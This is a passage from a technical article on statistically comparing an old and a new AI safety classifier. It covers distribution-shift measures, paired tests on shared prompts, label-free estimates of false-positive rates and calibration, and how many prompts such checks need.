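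All three measures respond weakly to changes among the highest scores. The table shows two of them for Dadok's queues, for a flag rate that doubles from 1%, and for the running example. The calculations assume that the largest gap between the curves is at the threshold, and the PSI is based on two groups, the inputs above the threshold and those below.

| Share above the threshold | Relative change | KS distance | PSI |
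|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 21% | +5% | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5% → 1.5% | +200% | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 1% → 2% | +100% | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 1.79% → 2.09% | +17% | 0.003 | 0.0005 |

The KS distance is the same for both of Dadok's queues because it measures absolute change, which she argued against using. The PSI differs between them because it includes a ratio, but it multiplies that ratio by the small absolute change.

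Lenders usually treat a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. By that rule, a doubling of the flag rate from 1% to 2% would count as stable. The rate would have to reach about 6.3% for the index to reach 0.1, and about 11% for it to reach 0.25. Splitting the scores into ten equal groups, a common choice, makes the index even less sensitive, because the top 1% is then only part of the top group. The same doubling increases that group's share from 10% to 11%, which gives an index of about 0.001.

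An alternative to fixed limits is to work out how large the index could become by chance. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simulation that draws many samples from the old distribution, calculates the index for each, and finds the value that only 5% of them exceed. For two groups and 100,000 new scores, that value is about 0.00004. An index of 0.007 is therefore far too large to be due to chance, even though it is only a fourteenth of the level at which lenders start to worry. Du Pisanie and colleagues criticize both approaches because fixed limits have little statistical justification and significance tests on very large samples will flag differences too small to matter.

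In credit scoring, a bank normally keeps the same model and uses the index to check whether its customers have changed. A safety team comparing two classifiers should run both on the same inputs. If it compares last month's scores from the old classifier with this month's from the new one, none of these measures can separate a change in the model from a change in the traffic.

The KS test needs large samples to detect small differences. With n scores in each sample, a distance is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). Detecting a distance of 0.01 therefore takes about 37,000 inputs per sample, and detecting the running example's distance of 0.003 takes about 410,000. A KS test on two separate samples of 100,000 prompts would miss this difference, even though the change at the threshold is 4.9 standard errors from zero in the same samples.

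The difference arises because the KS test has to allow for chance gaps anywhere along the curves, while a test at one threshold only has to allow for them at that threshold. Chance gaps are largest near the median score, where the chance error in the share of inputs scoring higher is about five times as large as at a threshold that flags 1%.

Sift's *Models in Disguise* (2017) uses a related bound on the error in a whole curve. If n scores come from one model, the probability that the measured curve is off by more than c in a given direction at any point is at most exp(−2nc²). Sift allowed an error of 0.25 percentage points with a probability of 2.5%, which requires about 300,000 scores. Counting errors in either direction doubles the probability to about 5%. Sift chose a small margin because its customers notice small changes at high scores, where there are few events. For a customer that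 blocks 0.5% of its orders, 0.25 points is half the blocked volume. At that one threshold, the same 300,000 scores would measure the blocked share to within about 0.025 points.

Distances that cover the whole range can also be large when no decision changes. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and the candidate raises every score below 0.10 by 0.02 and leaves the others alone. If 90% of all scores are below 0.10, the Wasserstein distance is 0.018. Moving 1% of prompts from 0.75 to 0.85 instead gives a distance of only 0.001, but it doubles the number of flags if the incumbent flagged 1% of prompts. The KS distance can be even more misleading in the first case, since it is at least 0.5 if the incumbent scored half of all prompts at least 0.01 but less than 0.03.

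The overlap coefficient, the area that two distributions have in common, has the same weakness. *Systems and methods detecting and mitigating anomalous shifts* (Sadaghiani, Gu and colleagues, 2019), a Sift patent, includes it among several ways to decide whether to block a new fraud model. In the patent's example, an overlap of 90% means a shift of 10%. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose the same measure for credit scoring because it is easy to interpret. But if the share of scores above a threshold doubles from 1% to 2% and the distributions otherwise keep their shape, they still overlap by 99%.

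### Quantile plots

A quantile plot compares scores that hold the same rank. For each share u, it finds the score that the top u of inputs reach with the incumbent, and the score that the top u reach with the candidate. These two scores are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of one point:

(t_old(u), t_new(u)), where p_old(t_old(u)) = u and p_new(t_new(u)) = u

If the two distributions are the same, every point lies on the diagonal. In an example from the patent, 20% of scores lie above 0.95 with the old model and above 0.90 with the new one. This gives the point (0.95, 0.90), which is 0.05 below the diagonal.

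A point below the diagonal means the candidate gives lower scores at that rank, so an unchanged threshold would flag fewer inputs. A point above it means higher scores and more flagged inputs. In the running example, the point for the top 1.79% has a horizontal coordinate of 0.80 and lies above the diagonal, because the candidate flags 2.09% of inputs at 0.80.

The vertical distance from the diagonal is how far the threshold would have to move to keep the flag rate the same, whereas θ is how much the flag rate changes if the threshold stays where it is. A distance of 0.01 may double the number of flags if many inputs score close to the threshold, while a distance of 0.20 may not matter if almost none do.

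Plotting the top 10%, 5%, 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%, along with the operator's current flag rate, is more useful than plotting evenly spaced points, because almost all of those would fall below the threshold. Converting the scores to logits also helps because it spreads out the values near 1.

### Scoring the same prompts with both models

The patent describes two ways to collect the scores. The new model can handle a small part of live traffic, such as 3%, while the old model handles other events, or it can run in shadow mode on the same events as the old one. Sadaghiani and colleagues prefer to give both models the same events because this reduces noise and narrows the confidence intervals. They give no figures, but the running example shows how large the gain can be.

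When both models score the same 100,000 prompts, every prompt falls into one of four cells:

| | Candidate flags | Candidate doesn't flag | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent flags | 1,400 | 390 | 1,790 |
| Incumbent doesn't flag | 690 | 97,520 | 98,210 |
| All | 2,090 | 97,910 | 100,000 |

The models agree on 98,920 prompts, which contribute nothing to the difference in flag rates. All of it comes from the 1,080 prompts on which they disagree. If the two flag rates were really equal, each of these prompts would be as likely to be a candidate-only flag as an incumbent-only flag, like the toss of a fair coin. The expected difference between the two counts would be zero, with a standard deviation of √1,080, or about 33. The actual difference is 300:

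z = (690 − 390) / √(690 + 390) = 9.1

This is McNemar's test. Separate samples with the same flag counts gave a z of only 4.9 because each sample had its own random mix of easy and difficult prompts.

Pairing also narrows SafetyNet's interval. For paired prompts, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

SE = √(1,080 / (1,790 × 2,090)) = 0.017

Pairing narrows the interval for θ from 9.7–24.3% to 12.9–20.7%. The whole interval is now above 10%, so the operator who tolerates changes of up to 10% gets an alarm that the separate samples didn't trigger. Without pairing, each model would have to score about 350,000 prompts to reach the same precision.

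The benefit of pairing depends on how often the models agree. If the candidate flagged everything the incumbent flags plus 300 more prompts, z would be 17.3. If the two sets of flags were unrelated, pairing would make almost no difference. A candidate that is an update of the incumbent will usually agree with it on most prompts.

A high z only shows that the flag rate has changed. With enough prompts, even a trivial change gives a high z, so the operator also needs to set a range of acceptable changes. The test also assumes that the prompts are independent. If a single script sent the same text 200 times and only the candidate flagged it, those 200 flags would be closer to one piece of evidence than to 200.

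Pairing also reveals changes that don show up in any comparison of distributions. Suppose the candidate flagged 390 prompts that the incumbent didn't, instead of 690. Both models would then flag 1,790 prompts and θ would be zero, but 780 prompts would get different decisions from the two models. The models could even have identical score distributions, with a KS distance, PSI and Wasserstein distance of zero.

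### Estimating the new false-positive rate

The flag rate on live traffic includes both harmful and benign prompts. An operator that has kept the benign prompts it used to set the threshold can measure false positives separately by scoring those prompts with the candidate and counting how many reach the threshold. The difficulty is again that few do, about ten in 1,000 at a 1% target.

Shire and Kim propose a check that uses all the stored prompts. Like their two-moment model, it needs only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update (μ₀ and σ₀) and after it (μ₁ and σ₁). It treats both sets of scores as bell curves and compares the areas above the threshold T:

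G = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Here Φ̄(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. G is an estimate of the new false-positive rate divided by the old one. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

If the mean rises by half a standard deviation, a 1% rate becomes about 3.4%, so G is 3.4, which triggers an alarm. Much smaller changes also trigger one, because G reaches 2 if the mean rises by 0.27 standard deviations or the standard deviation grows by 13%.

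The main advantage of this estimate is that it needs fewer prompts than counting. Shire and Kim found that it separated damaging updates from harmless ones better than counting did with 200 stored prompts, about two of which would be above the threshold. Its main disadvantage is that real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly. Part of the error cancels out because the formula makes the same assumption about both models.

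Shire and Kim's probes produce logits, which can take any value. If a classifier produces scores from 0 to 1, the operator should probably convert them to logits before using the formula, because benign scores cluster near zero and don't form a bell curve. The check also doesn't use harmful prompts, so it can't detect a change in the true-positive rate.

### Which checks find a damaging update

Shire and Kim compared this check with four others on the updates in their first phase. They tested probes at every second layer of each language model, which gave 156 results. As before, damage meant that the false-positive rate at least doubled or halved. They measured that rate on a separate set of benign prompts.

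One of the other checks counted the stored benign prompts above the threshold before and after the update. Another ran a KS test on the scores of those prompts. A third used average thresholded confidence, a method originally designed to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled data from the share of its predictions above a chosen confidence level. The fourth used Duan's criteria, raising an alarm if AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70.

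In the table, sensitivity is the share of damaging updates for which a check raised an alarm. Specificity is the share of non-damaging updates for which it raised no alarm.

| Check | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Direct count | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| KS test | 0.966 | 0.543 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.479 | above 0.898 |
| AUROC rule | 0.019 | 1.000 |

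The AUROC rule flagged only two of the 156 results, although about 103 were damaging. An operator who relied on it would have installed almost all the damaging updates.

The KS test missed the fewest damaging updates, despite its weakness at high scores, probably because replacing the language model shifts the benign scores as a group, which a KS test detects easily. The test would be less reliable if an update changed the scores of only a small group of prompts near the threshold.

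The test's low specificity has the same cause. With 1,000 prompts and the usual 5% significance level, moving every score up by about 0.15 standard deviations is enough to trigger an alarm, but a shift that small raises a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.5%. Shire and Kim don't state which significance level they used. A stricter one would have reduced the false alarms but missed more of the damaging updates.

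False alarms would matter more in routine use than these results suggest, because about two-thirds of the 156 updates were damaging. If only 10 of every 100 updates were damaging, then at the rates in the table the KS test would find nearly all 10 but also raise about 41 false alarms. The estimated-rate check would find about nine and raise about nine false alarms. A team using the KS test would get about four false alarms for every real one, and may start to ignore the alarms.

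Estimating the rate and counting directly performed about equally well. Counting found about two more of the 103 damaging updates and raised less than one extra false alarm. Shire and Kim give no margins of error for these figures, and the 156 results come from only seven updates, two of which they tested on a second dataset. Results from different layers of the same model are also likely to be similar. Direct counting also produces errors, because the stored prompts and the test prompts are different samples.

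The estimated-rate check was less accurate for some updates than it was overall. When Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following version replaced the base model, the check detected only about one of the three damaged layers. When Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-3-8B, the check wrongly flagged two of the three undamaged layers. It did better in the LoRA fine-tuning experiments, with a sensitivity of 0.959 and a specificity of 0.988.

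The check did worse when the researchers shifted all the scores up or down by the same amount. It still found 95.1% of the damaging shifts, but correctly cleared only 56.8% of the others. Changing the alarm level doesn't seem to be an easy way to improve the check. When the researchers raised the lower limit from 0.5 to 0.67, it gave six more alarms in the 156 results, none for a damaging update.

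The thresholded-confidence check had low sensitivity partly because of where its alarm level was set. When updates were ranked without using an alarm level, it separated damaging ones from harmless ones slightly better than the estimated-rate check did, with an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.952. A different alarm level would probably have found many more of the damaging updates.

Comparing the language models' hidden states could not replace comparing scores. Shire and Kim used centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of how similar two models' hidden states are. A value of 1 means that they match apart from rotation and scale. For the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, the value was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled.

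## What does a difference reveal without labels?

In the running example, the candidate flags 300 more prompts than the incumbent, and a paired test rules out chance as the reason. The operator still can't tell whether the candidate is better, because that depends on which prompts are harmful. To find out, the operator needs labels, which are judgements of whether each prompt is harmful, usually made by trained reviewers. Labels are expensive, but the scores alone can be enough to prove that at least one of the two models is miscalibrated. Without further assumptions, they are not enough to prove which one, or which model catches more harm.

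### When the mean scores differ

A calibrated model's mean score equals the prevalence, because its scores add up to the number of harmful inputs. In symbols, let S be the score, and let Y be 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a benign one:

mean of S = mean of E[Y | S] = mean of Y = prevalence

Here E[Y | S] is the average of Y among inputs with the same score, which equals S if the model is calibrated.

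Two calibrated models must therefore have the same mean score on the same prompts, because the prevalence is the same for both. Suppose the incumbent's mean score in the running example is 0.018 and the candidate's is 0.031. The means differ by 0.013, so at least one of them is off by 0.0065 or more, whatever the prevalence is. The scores alone don't show which, because the incumbent's mean would be right if 1.8% of the prompts were harmful, and the candidate's would be right if 3.1% were.

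Chance explains very little of this gap. With 100,000 prompts, a calibrated model's mean score would typically be within 0.001 of the actual share of harmful prompts. A model's expected calibration error can't be smaller than the error in its mean score, so the gap means that at least one of the two models has an expected calibration error of 0.0065 or more.

An outside estimate of the prevalence, usually from labelling a sample, allows a stronger conclusion. At the running example's prevalence of 1%, both mean scores are too high, the incumbent's by 0.008 and the candidate's by 0.021. Even without the means, the flag rates would show that neither model is calibrated. At least 80% of the prompts a calibrated model flags at a threshold of 0.80 are harmful, so it could flag at most 1.25% of these prompts, and both models flag more.

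Equal mean scores do not show whether the candidate is well calibrated. Randomly shuffling its scores among the prompts would leave the mean unchanged, but the scores would no longer be related to harm.

### Contradictions that the means can hide

The same reasoning works for groups of prompts. Suppose the incumbent gives 10,000 prompts a score of 0.02. The candidate gives 600 prompts a score of 0.90, and all 600 are among those 10,000. If the incumbent is calibrated, 200 of the 10,000 are harmful, but if the candidate is calibrated, 540 of the 600 are. The two models therefore cannot both be calibrated, even if they have the same mean score over all traffic.

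*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls two models mutually calibrated if some set of labels would make both calibrated. It gives an example of two models that contradict each other when forecasting whether an investment will double in value. One always forecasts 50%, while the other forecasts 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the rest, which averages 40%. A trader could offer each model a bet that looks profitable by that model's forecast and still make a profit on average, however the investments turned out.

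If the operator knows that one of the models is calibrated, they can use such a contradiction to improve the other without labels. Suppose the constant 50% forecast in the example is calibrated. The other model's forecasts must then average 50% too, and the smallest correction raises them from 10% and 70% to 20% and 80%. This lowers the Brier score by 0.01, however the successful investments are divided between the two groups. Kong and colleagues prove that a correction with this guarantee exists only if the models are not mutually calibrated.

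Kong and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with three families of language models of about 8 billion parameters. They used the base version of each model, which tends to be better calibrated, as the reference for the more accurate but overconfident instruction-following version. On the MMLU-Redux benchmark, the expected calibration error fell from 0.127 to 0.035 for Qwen3 and from 0.166 to 0.022 for Ministral. Both errors were lower than with temperature scaling, a standard correction that they fitted with labels. For Llama 3.1, the error fell only from 0.253 to 0.134, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.036.

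A safety operator rarely has a reference it can trust to be calibrated. Guard models are often overconfident, and the incumbent in the running example is. If the operator treated it as calibrated, the method would fit the candidate's scores to the incumbent's errors. The guarantee weakens as the reference's calibration error grows, and Kong and colleagues suggest using a small labelled set to choose the reference when there is no other evidence for it.

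### How two calibrated models can disagree

A large difference between two score distributions doesn't have to mean that either model is miscalibrated. In the following example, the incumbent gives 1,000 prompts the same score, and the candidate divides them into two groups:

| Model | Score | Prompts | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Candidate | 0.02 | 500 | 10 |
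| Candidate | 0.18 | 500 | 90 |

Both models are calibrated and have a mean score of 0.10, but at a threshold of 0.15 the number of flags rises from 0 to 500. Any check on flag rates would raise an alarm, although the only change is that the candidate separates harmful prompts from benign ones better. The operator may still not want the new flags, because 82% of them are on benign prompts, even though they catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones.

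*Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) retells an example by the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg about two calibrated weather forecasters. The less refined one gives the long-run frequency of rain every day, while the more refined one forecasts either 0% or 100% and is always right. DeGroot and Fienberg concluded that calibration is not enough to judge a forecaster, and that calibrated forecasters should be compared by their refinement.

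In the 1950s, David Blackwell had given a more general definition. One source of information is more informative than another if everyone who acts on it does at least as well, whatever their costs and benefits. A calibrated candidate meets this definition if the information behind its scores includes all the information behind a calibrated incumbent's. The reason is a short piece of algebra. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) defines a calibrated forecast as the expected outcome given the forecaster's information, so

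old = E[Y | incumbent's information]

new = E[Y | candidate's information]

If the candidate has all of the incumbent's information and more, its scores divide each of the incumbent's groups more finely. Averaging them over a group then gives back the incumbent's score:

E[new | old] = old

An operator can test this without labels by grouping prompts according to the incumbent's score and averaging the candidate's scores in each group. In the example above, 500 scores of 0.02 and 500 of 0.18 average 0.10, as they should.

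The condition is stricter than it may seem. Two classifiers can read the same text and still use different information from it. A retrained model may pick up new signs of harm and lose some that the old one recognised. Here is such a case, with the number of harmful prompts in each group:

| | Candidate 0.05 | Candidate 0.15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent 0.02 | 2 of 250 | 8 of 250 | 10 of 500 |
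| Incumbent 0.18 | 23 of 250 | 67 of 250 | 90 of 500 |
| All | 25 of 500 | 75 of 500 | 100 of 1,000 |

Both models are again calibrated, but the candidate gives an average score of 0.10 to the prompts that the incumbent scores at 0.02, so the test fails. A failure can therefore mean that either model is miscalibrated, or only that the candidate lacks some of the incumbent's information.

Passing the test doesn't prove calibration either. An exact copy of the incumbent would pass, however badly calibrated the incumbent was. A pass does prove that the models are mutually calibrated, meaning that both would be calibrated if each prompt were harmful with a probability equal to the candidate's score. The actual labels may be quite different from what those probabilities would produce.

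### Comparing informativeness from the distributions

If both models are calibrated, the operator can compare how informative they are without matching up the scores of individual prompts. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) defines Blackwell's ordering through the separate distributions of the forecasts. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, also measure the size of the difference. For each model, let A(t) be the area up to t under the curve that gives the share of scores at or below each value. The candidate's advantage over the incumbent is

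2 × maximum over all t of [A_new(t) − A_old(t)]

This is the most anyone could gain on average by using the candidate instead of the incumbent, when the outcome changes the payoff of any action by at most 1. Swapping the two models in the formula gives the incumbent's advantage over the candidate. In the example with scores of 0.02 and 0.18, the candidate's advantage is 0.08 and the incumbent's is zero, so the candidate is at least as useful for every decision. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is also 0.08, but it is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is more informative. For some pairs of models, both advantages are positive, and the better choice depends on the decision.

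The comparison means little if the models are not calibrated. The formula would also give an advantage of 0.08 to a candidate that assigned scores of 0.02 and 0.18 to the same 1,000 prompts at random. Feng and colleagues extend the measure to miscalibrated models, but the extended version requires the actual frequency of harm at each score, which an operator can't calculate without labels.

Evidence of miscalibration is not by itself a reason to reject a candidate. Feng and colleagues describe a forecast that correctly gives a 0% or 100% chance of rain on 99% of days. On the remaining days it gives 49% when the true chance is 51%, or the reverse. This forecast is slightly miscalibrated, but no decision-maker would do better with a calibrated one that gives 50% every day.

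### When the ranks stay the same

Sometimes the candidate ranks all prompts exactly as the incumbent does, and only the numbers differ. Each new score is then an increasing function of the old one:

new = g(old)

If the new classifier doubles the odds behind every score, an old score of 0.80 becomes 0.889. An operator can recognise this without labels by plotting each prompt's new score against its old one, because the points form a single rising curve.

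In this case, we can keep every decision the same using only the scores. If g(0.80) is 0.889, the new classifier with a threshold of 0.889 flags exactly the prompts that the old one flagged at 0.80. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that an increasing rescaling preserves the decisions at matching thresholds, and therefore the trade-off between true and false positives, except where it creates ties. If g gives several old scores the same new score, no threshold can separate them.

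A pure rescaling also allows a much stricter test of calibration than comparing means. The prompts that used to score 0.80 now score 0.889, and the share of them that is harmful cannot be both 80% and 88.9%. At least one model must be off by 0.044 or more at that score. The same reasoning applies to every score that changed, so both models can be calibrated only if the rescaling changed no scores. The operator can't tell from the scores which model is wrong, but it doesn't need to know that to keep its old decisions.

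In the running example, at a threshold of 0.80, the incumbent alone flags 390 prompts and the candidate alone flags 690. The difference is therefore not a pure rescaling, which would make one model's flags include all of the other's. The candidate scores all of the 390 below all of the 690, and the incumbent scores them above, so no threshold for the candidate can reproduce the incumbent's decisions.

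### Two sets of labels that fit the same scores

The scores alone can't show whether a change in ranking is an improvement. The table gives two possible sets of labels, world A and world B, for the running example.

| | All prompts | Harmful in world A | Harmful in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models flag | 1,400 | 780 | 650 |
| Only the incumbent flags | 390 | 20 | 150 |
| Only the candidate flags | 690 | 170 | 50 |
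| Neither model flags | 97,520 | 30 | 150 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The incumbent catches 800 harmful prompts in both worlds. The candidate catches 780 + 170 = 950 in world A but only 650 + 50 = 700 in world B. The candidate's false-positive rate is 1.15% in world A and 1.40% in world B, compared with the incumbent's 1% in both. An operator might well accept the candidate in world A, where it catches 150 more harmful prompts and raises 150 more false alarms. In world B it is worse than the incumbent on both measures.

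Every prompt has the same two scores in both worlds, so anything the operator computes from the scores is also the same in both. This includes the flag rates, the mean scores, the distances between the distributions and the averages in the E[new | old] test. A larger sample of unlabelled traffic wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimates of these quantities more precise.

Even if we know the prevalence of harmful prompts and how many the incumbent catches, the number the candidate catches could vary widely. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful prompts and the incumbent catches 800. The candidate could catch all 1,000 if it flags those 800 and the other 200. It could also catch as few as 410, if all 390 prompts that only the incumbent flags are harmful and none of the 690 that only the candidate flags are.

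We can tell from the prevalence that the candidate has a higher false-positive rate at 0.80 than the incumbent. The candidate flags 2,090 prompts, but only 1,000 prompts are harmful. Even if it catches all of them, 1,090 of its flags are wrong, compared with 990 for the incumbent.

The ambiguity would remain even if both models were calibrated. Their error rates would then follow from their scores, but the scores still wouldn't determine which model is right when they disagree. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) notes that the same joint distribution of calibrated forecasts can fit many different underlying probabilities. In the earlier table with four groups, 2 of the prompts that both models score low are harmful. That count could be anything from 0 to 10, and both models would stay calibrated if the other three groups were adjusted to match. Of the 250 prompts that only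 the candidate scores high, anywhere from 0 to 10 could be harmful.

### Why no correction works for every update

According to Shire and Kim, the anonymous 2026 submission *Rankings survive, scales drift* proves that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can produce calibrated scores for every model update. The submission studies probes that predict the errors of models that process both images and text.

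Suppose two updates produce the same overall distribution of scores and each gives high scores to 2,090 prompts, which are then flagged. After one update, 950 of the flagged prompts are harmful, and after the other, 700 are. A correction computed from the scores alone would be the same for both updates, so the flagged prompts would have the same average corrected score. Calibration would require that average to be 45.5% after the first update and 33.5% after the second, so the correction cannot calibrate both.

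If the only change is that every score has moved by the same amount, the operator can estimate that shift from unlabelled inputs and subtract it. *Rankings survive, scales drift* found that further training mostly moved a probe's scores this way, but in Shire and Kim's own tests the spread of the benign scores often changed too. The mean could also rise because traffic has become more harmful, and subtracting the rise would then hide the increase in harm.

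*CyberCane* (2026), a paper on detecting phishing emails, tested a different assumption, that the scores of unlabelled mail form two groups. The researchers fitted two bell curves to the scores, treated the lower one as legitimate mail, and set the threshold to flag 1% of it. On one collection of emails, this reduced false alarms from conventionally trained detectors, but those originally calibrated on either of two other collections still flagged 5% to 10% of legitimate mail. The paper's own detector flagged at most 0.3% of legitimate mail and caught 62% of the phishing, though it had no such advantage on older collections. A safety classifier's scores probably fit the assumption less well when only 1% of prompts are harmful, because high-scoring benign prompts can outnumber the harmful ones.

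*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studied a probe that estimates whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the probe was right 13.8% of the time at its old threshold and 86.8% at a threshold chosen for that benchmark. Some label-free methods cannot repair a bad threshold like this. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, so no score crosses 0.5 and no decision at that threshold changes. Other methods estimate the new prevalence from the share of inputs the model flags, but that share depends on the threshold that has stopped working.

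Methods of that kind assume label shift, in which the prevalence of harmful inputs changes but the distribution of scores within each class, harmful or benign, stays the same. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, treats label shift and covariate shift as separate hypotheses to test. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for a given input doesn't. When a new classifier scores the same prompts as the old one, the prevalence stays fixed and the score distributions change, which is the opposite of label shift.

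Calibration can be tested without labels when theory supplies the missing information. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) does this for the results of many statistical tests. If there is no real effect, a test's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the distribution of p-values for one of the two classes is known in advance. No theory predicts how a new classifier will score benign prompts, so an operator has to measure that on prompts already known to be benign, as Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check does. Those prompts are labelled data, though for only one of the two classes.

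### Estimating performance from the scores themselves

Researchers have developed many ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. The simplest treats the scores as true probabilities. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) gives the formula for a perfectly calibrated model with a threshold of 0.5. A flagged input with score s counts as s correct decisions, an unflagged one counts as 1 − s, and the average over all inputs is the estimated accuracy.

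Accuracy is of little use when harm is rare, because a classifier that flags nothing is right 99% of the time at a prevalence of 1%. The same reasoning gives a more useful estimate:

estimated true-positive rate = sum of the flagged inputs' scores / sum of all scores

The estimate can be higher for the model that catches less of the harm. With a mean of 0.018, the incumbent's 100,000 scores add up to 1,800. Its 1,790 flagged prompts each score between 0.80 and 1, so their scores add up to at least 1,432, and the estimated true-positive rate is between 80% and 99%. The candidate's scores add up to 3,100, and those of its flagged prompts to between 1,672 and 2,090, so its estimated rate is between 54% and 67%. The incumbent's estimate is higher, although in world A it catches 80% of the harm and the candidate catches 95%.

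The method fails here because it assumes that the scores are calibrated, which is part of what the operator is trying to find out. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* warns that uncalibrated scores give biased estimates, and uses labelled examples to correct the scores first. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with medical images. It adjusts a model's confidence until the estimated performance matches the real performance on labelled validation data, then applies the same adjustment to new data. A correction fitted to the incumbent's scores can't be expected to suit the candidate's, so the operator would need to fit a new one with labels for the candidate.

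The medical paper also argues that existing methods of this kind generalise poorly when one class is much rarer than the other. Its method adjusts each class separately to reduce the bias against the rare one. Harmful prompts are often rare enough to cause the same problem. In the running example, a single adjustment for all traffic would depend almost entirely on the 99,000 benign prompts.

*On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (2023) discusses average thresholded confidence, the method that Shire and Kim adapted into one of their checks. The method uses labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. On new data, the share above that threshold is the estimated accuracy. This estimate also relies on a relationship between confidence and correctness that an update can change.

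Other methods combine a few labels with many unlabelled scores. Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012), in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, model the distribution of scores in each class to estimate a classifier's performance with as few as 10 labels. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) estimates the accuracy, AUROC and calibration error of several classifiers from 20 to 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled examples. Such small sets of labels are less useful when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 10 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones, and even a sample of 100 has a 37% chance. An operator who can label only a few prompts would learn more by choosing them from the 1,080 on which the two models disagree.

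## Which prompts should both models score?

Before the switch, an operator can have both models score stored prompts that it knows to be benign, stored prompts that it knows to be harmful, and live traffic that nobody has labelled. Each source measures something different:

| Prompts | What the flags on them measure | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Stored benign prompts | False-positive rate | How much harm the model catches |
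| Stored harmful prompts | True-positive rate for the harms in the set | False alarms, and other kinds of harm |
| Unlabelled live traffic | Flag rate | Which flags are right |

Stored prompts need no new labels as long as the policy stays the same, because changing the model doesn't change whether a prompt is benign. Shire and Kim note that the operator must keep the prompts, not just their old scores, since the new model has to score the same text. This may be difficult for a company that deletes user prompts after a set period.

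An operator can learn more from benign prompts and traffic together than from either alone. In the running example, the operator could use stored benign prompts that resemble the benign traffic to find out whether the candidate's false-positive rate is 1.15%, as in world A, or 1.40%, as in world B. Multiplying that rate by the roughly 99,000 benign prompts in the traffic gives the number of false alarms. The remaining flags, 950 in world A or 700 in world B, must be on harmful prompts. The operator still doesn't know how many harmful prompts the candidate missed.

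Labelling only the flagged texts from live traffic doesn't show what the classifiers missed either. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compares safety classifiers on real prompts from Polish users, but the researchers labelled only texts that at least one classifier had flagged. They found that just 7.8% of the texts flagged by the smallest Llama Guard 3 model were harmful by that model's own definition, but they could not report recall because harmful texts that every classifier missed had no label.

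### The same prompts in the same period

When the two models' flags come from different months, even a small change in prevalence can look like a difference between the models. If prevalence rose from 1% to 1.38%, the incumbent would flag 2,090 of 100,000 prompts, as many as the candidate flags at 1%. A fall in prevalence could also hide a real difference. In world A, if prevalence fell to 0.68%, the candidate would flag only 1,790 prompts, and the operator would conclude that nothing had changed.

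Scoring the same prompts with both models removes this problem. Feedzai's system, as Correia and colleagues describe it, can run any number of models in shadow mode on the same transactions. But for some of their published results, they evaluated the old two-model system on the three months before an update and the three-model system on the three months after it. The reported rise of 1.1 percentage points in the share of fraud caught also seems to be measured across those periods, so a change in the fraud could explain part of it.

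Even when both models score the same prompts, the sampling period matters because the gap between their flag rates depends on prevalence. In world B the candidate is worse than the incumbent on both error rates, and at a prevalence of 1% it flags 300 more prompts. If prevalence rose to 5% and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 4,830 prompts and the incumbent 4,950. A shadow run in a quiet week would show the candidate adding work for reviewers, but during a wave of abuse it would send them fewer cases than the incumbent and miss more harmful prompts.

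Shadow mode also leaves a gap for classifiers that score replies. When the incumbent blocks a prompt, the chatbot never writes a reply, so the candidate can score only replies that got past the incumbent's filter. Stored conversations can fill this gap.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a model flags a share p of the prompts in some population, and the operator measures that share on n of them. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side. Setting that distance equal to a fraction r of p, and treating 1 − p as 1 because p is small, gives

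n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, uses this rule for security classifiers at Cisco, and gives the number of benign prompts it requires:

| False-positive rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 640 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |

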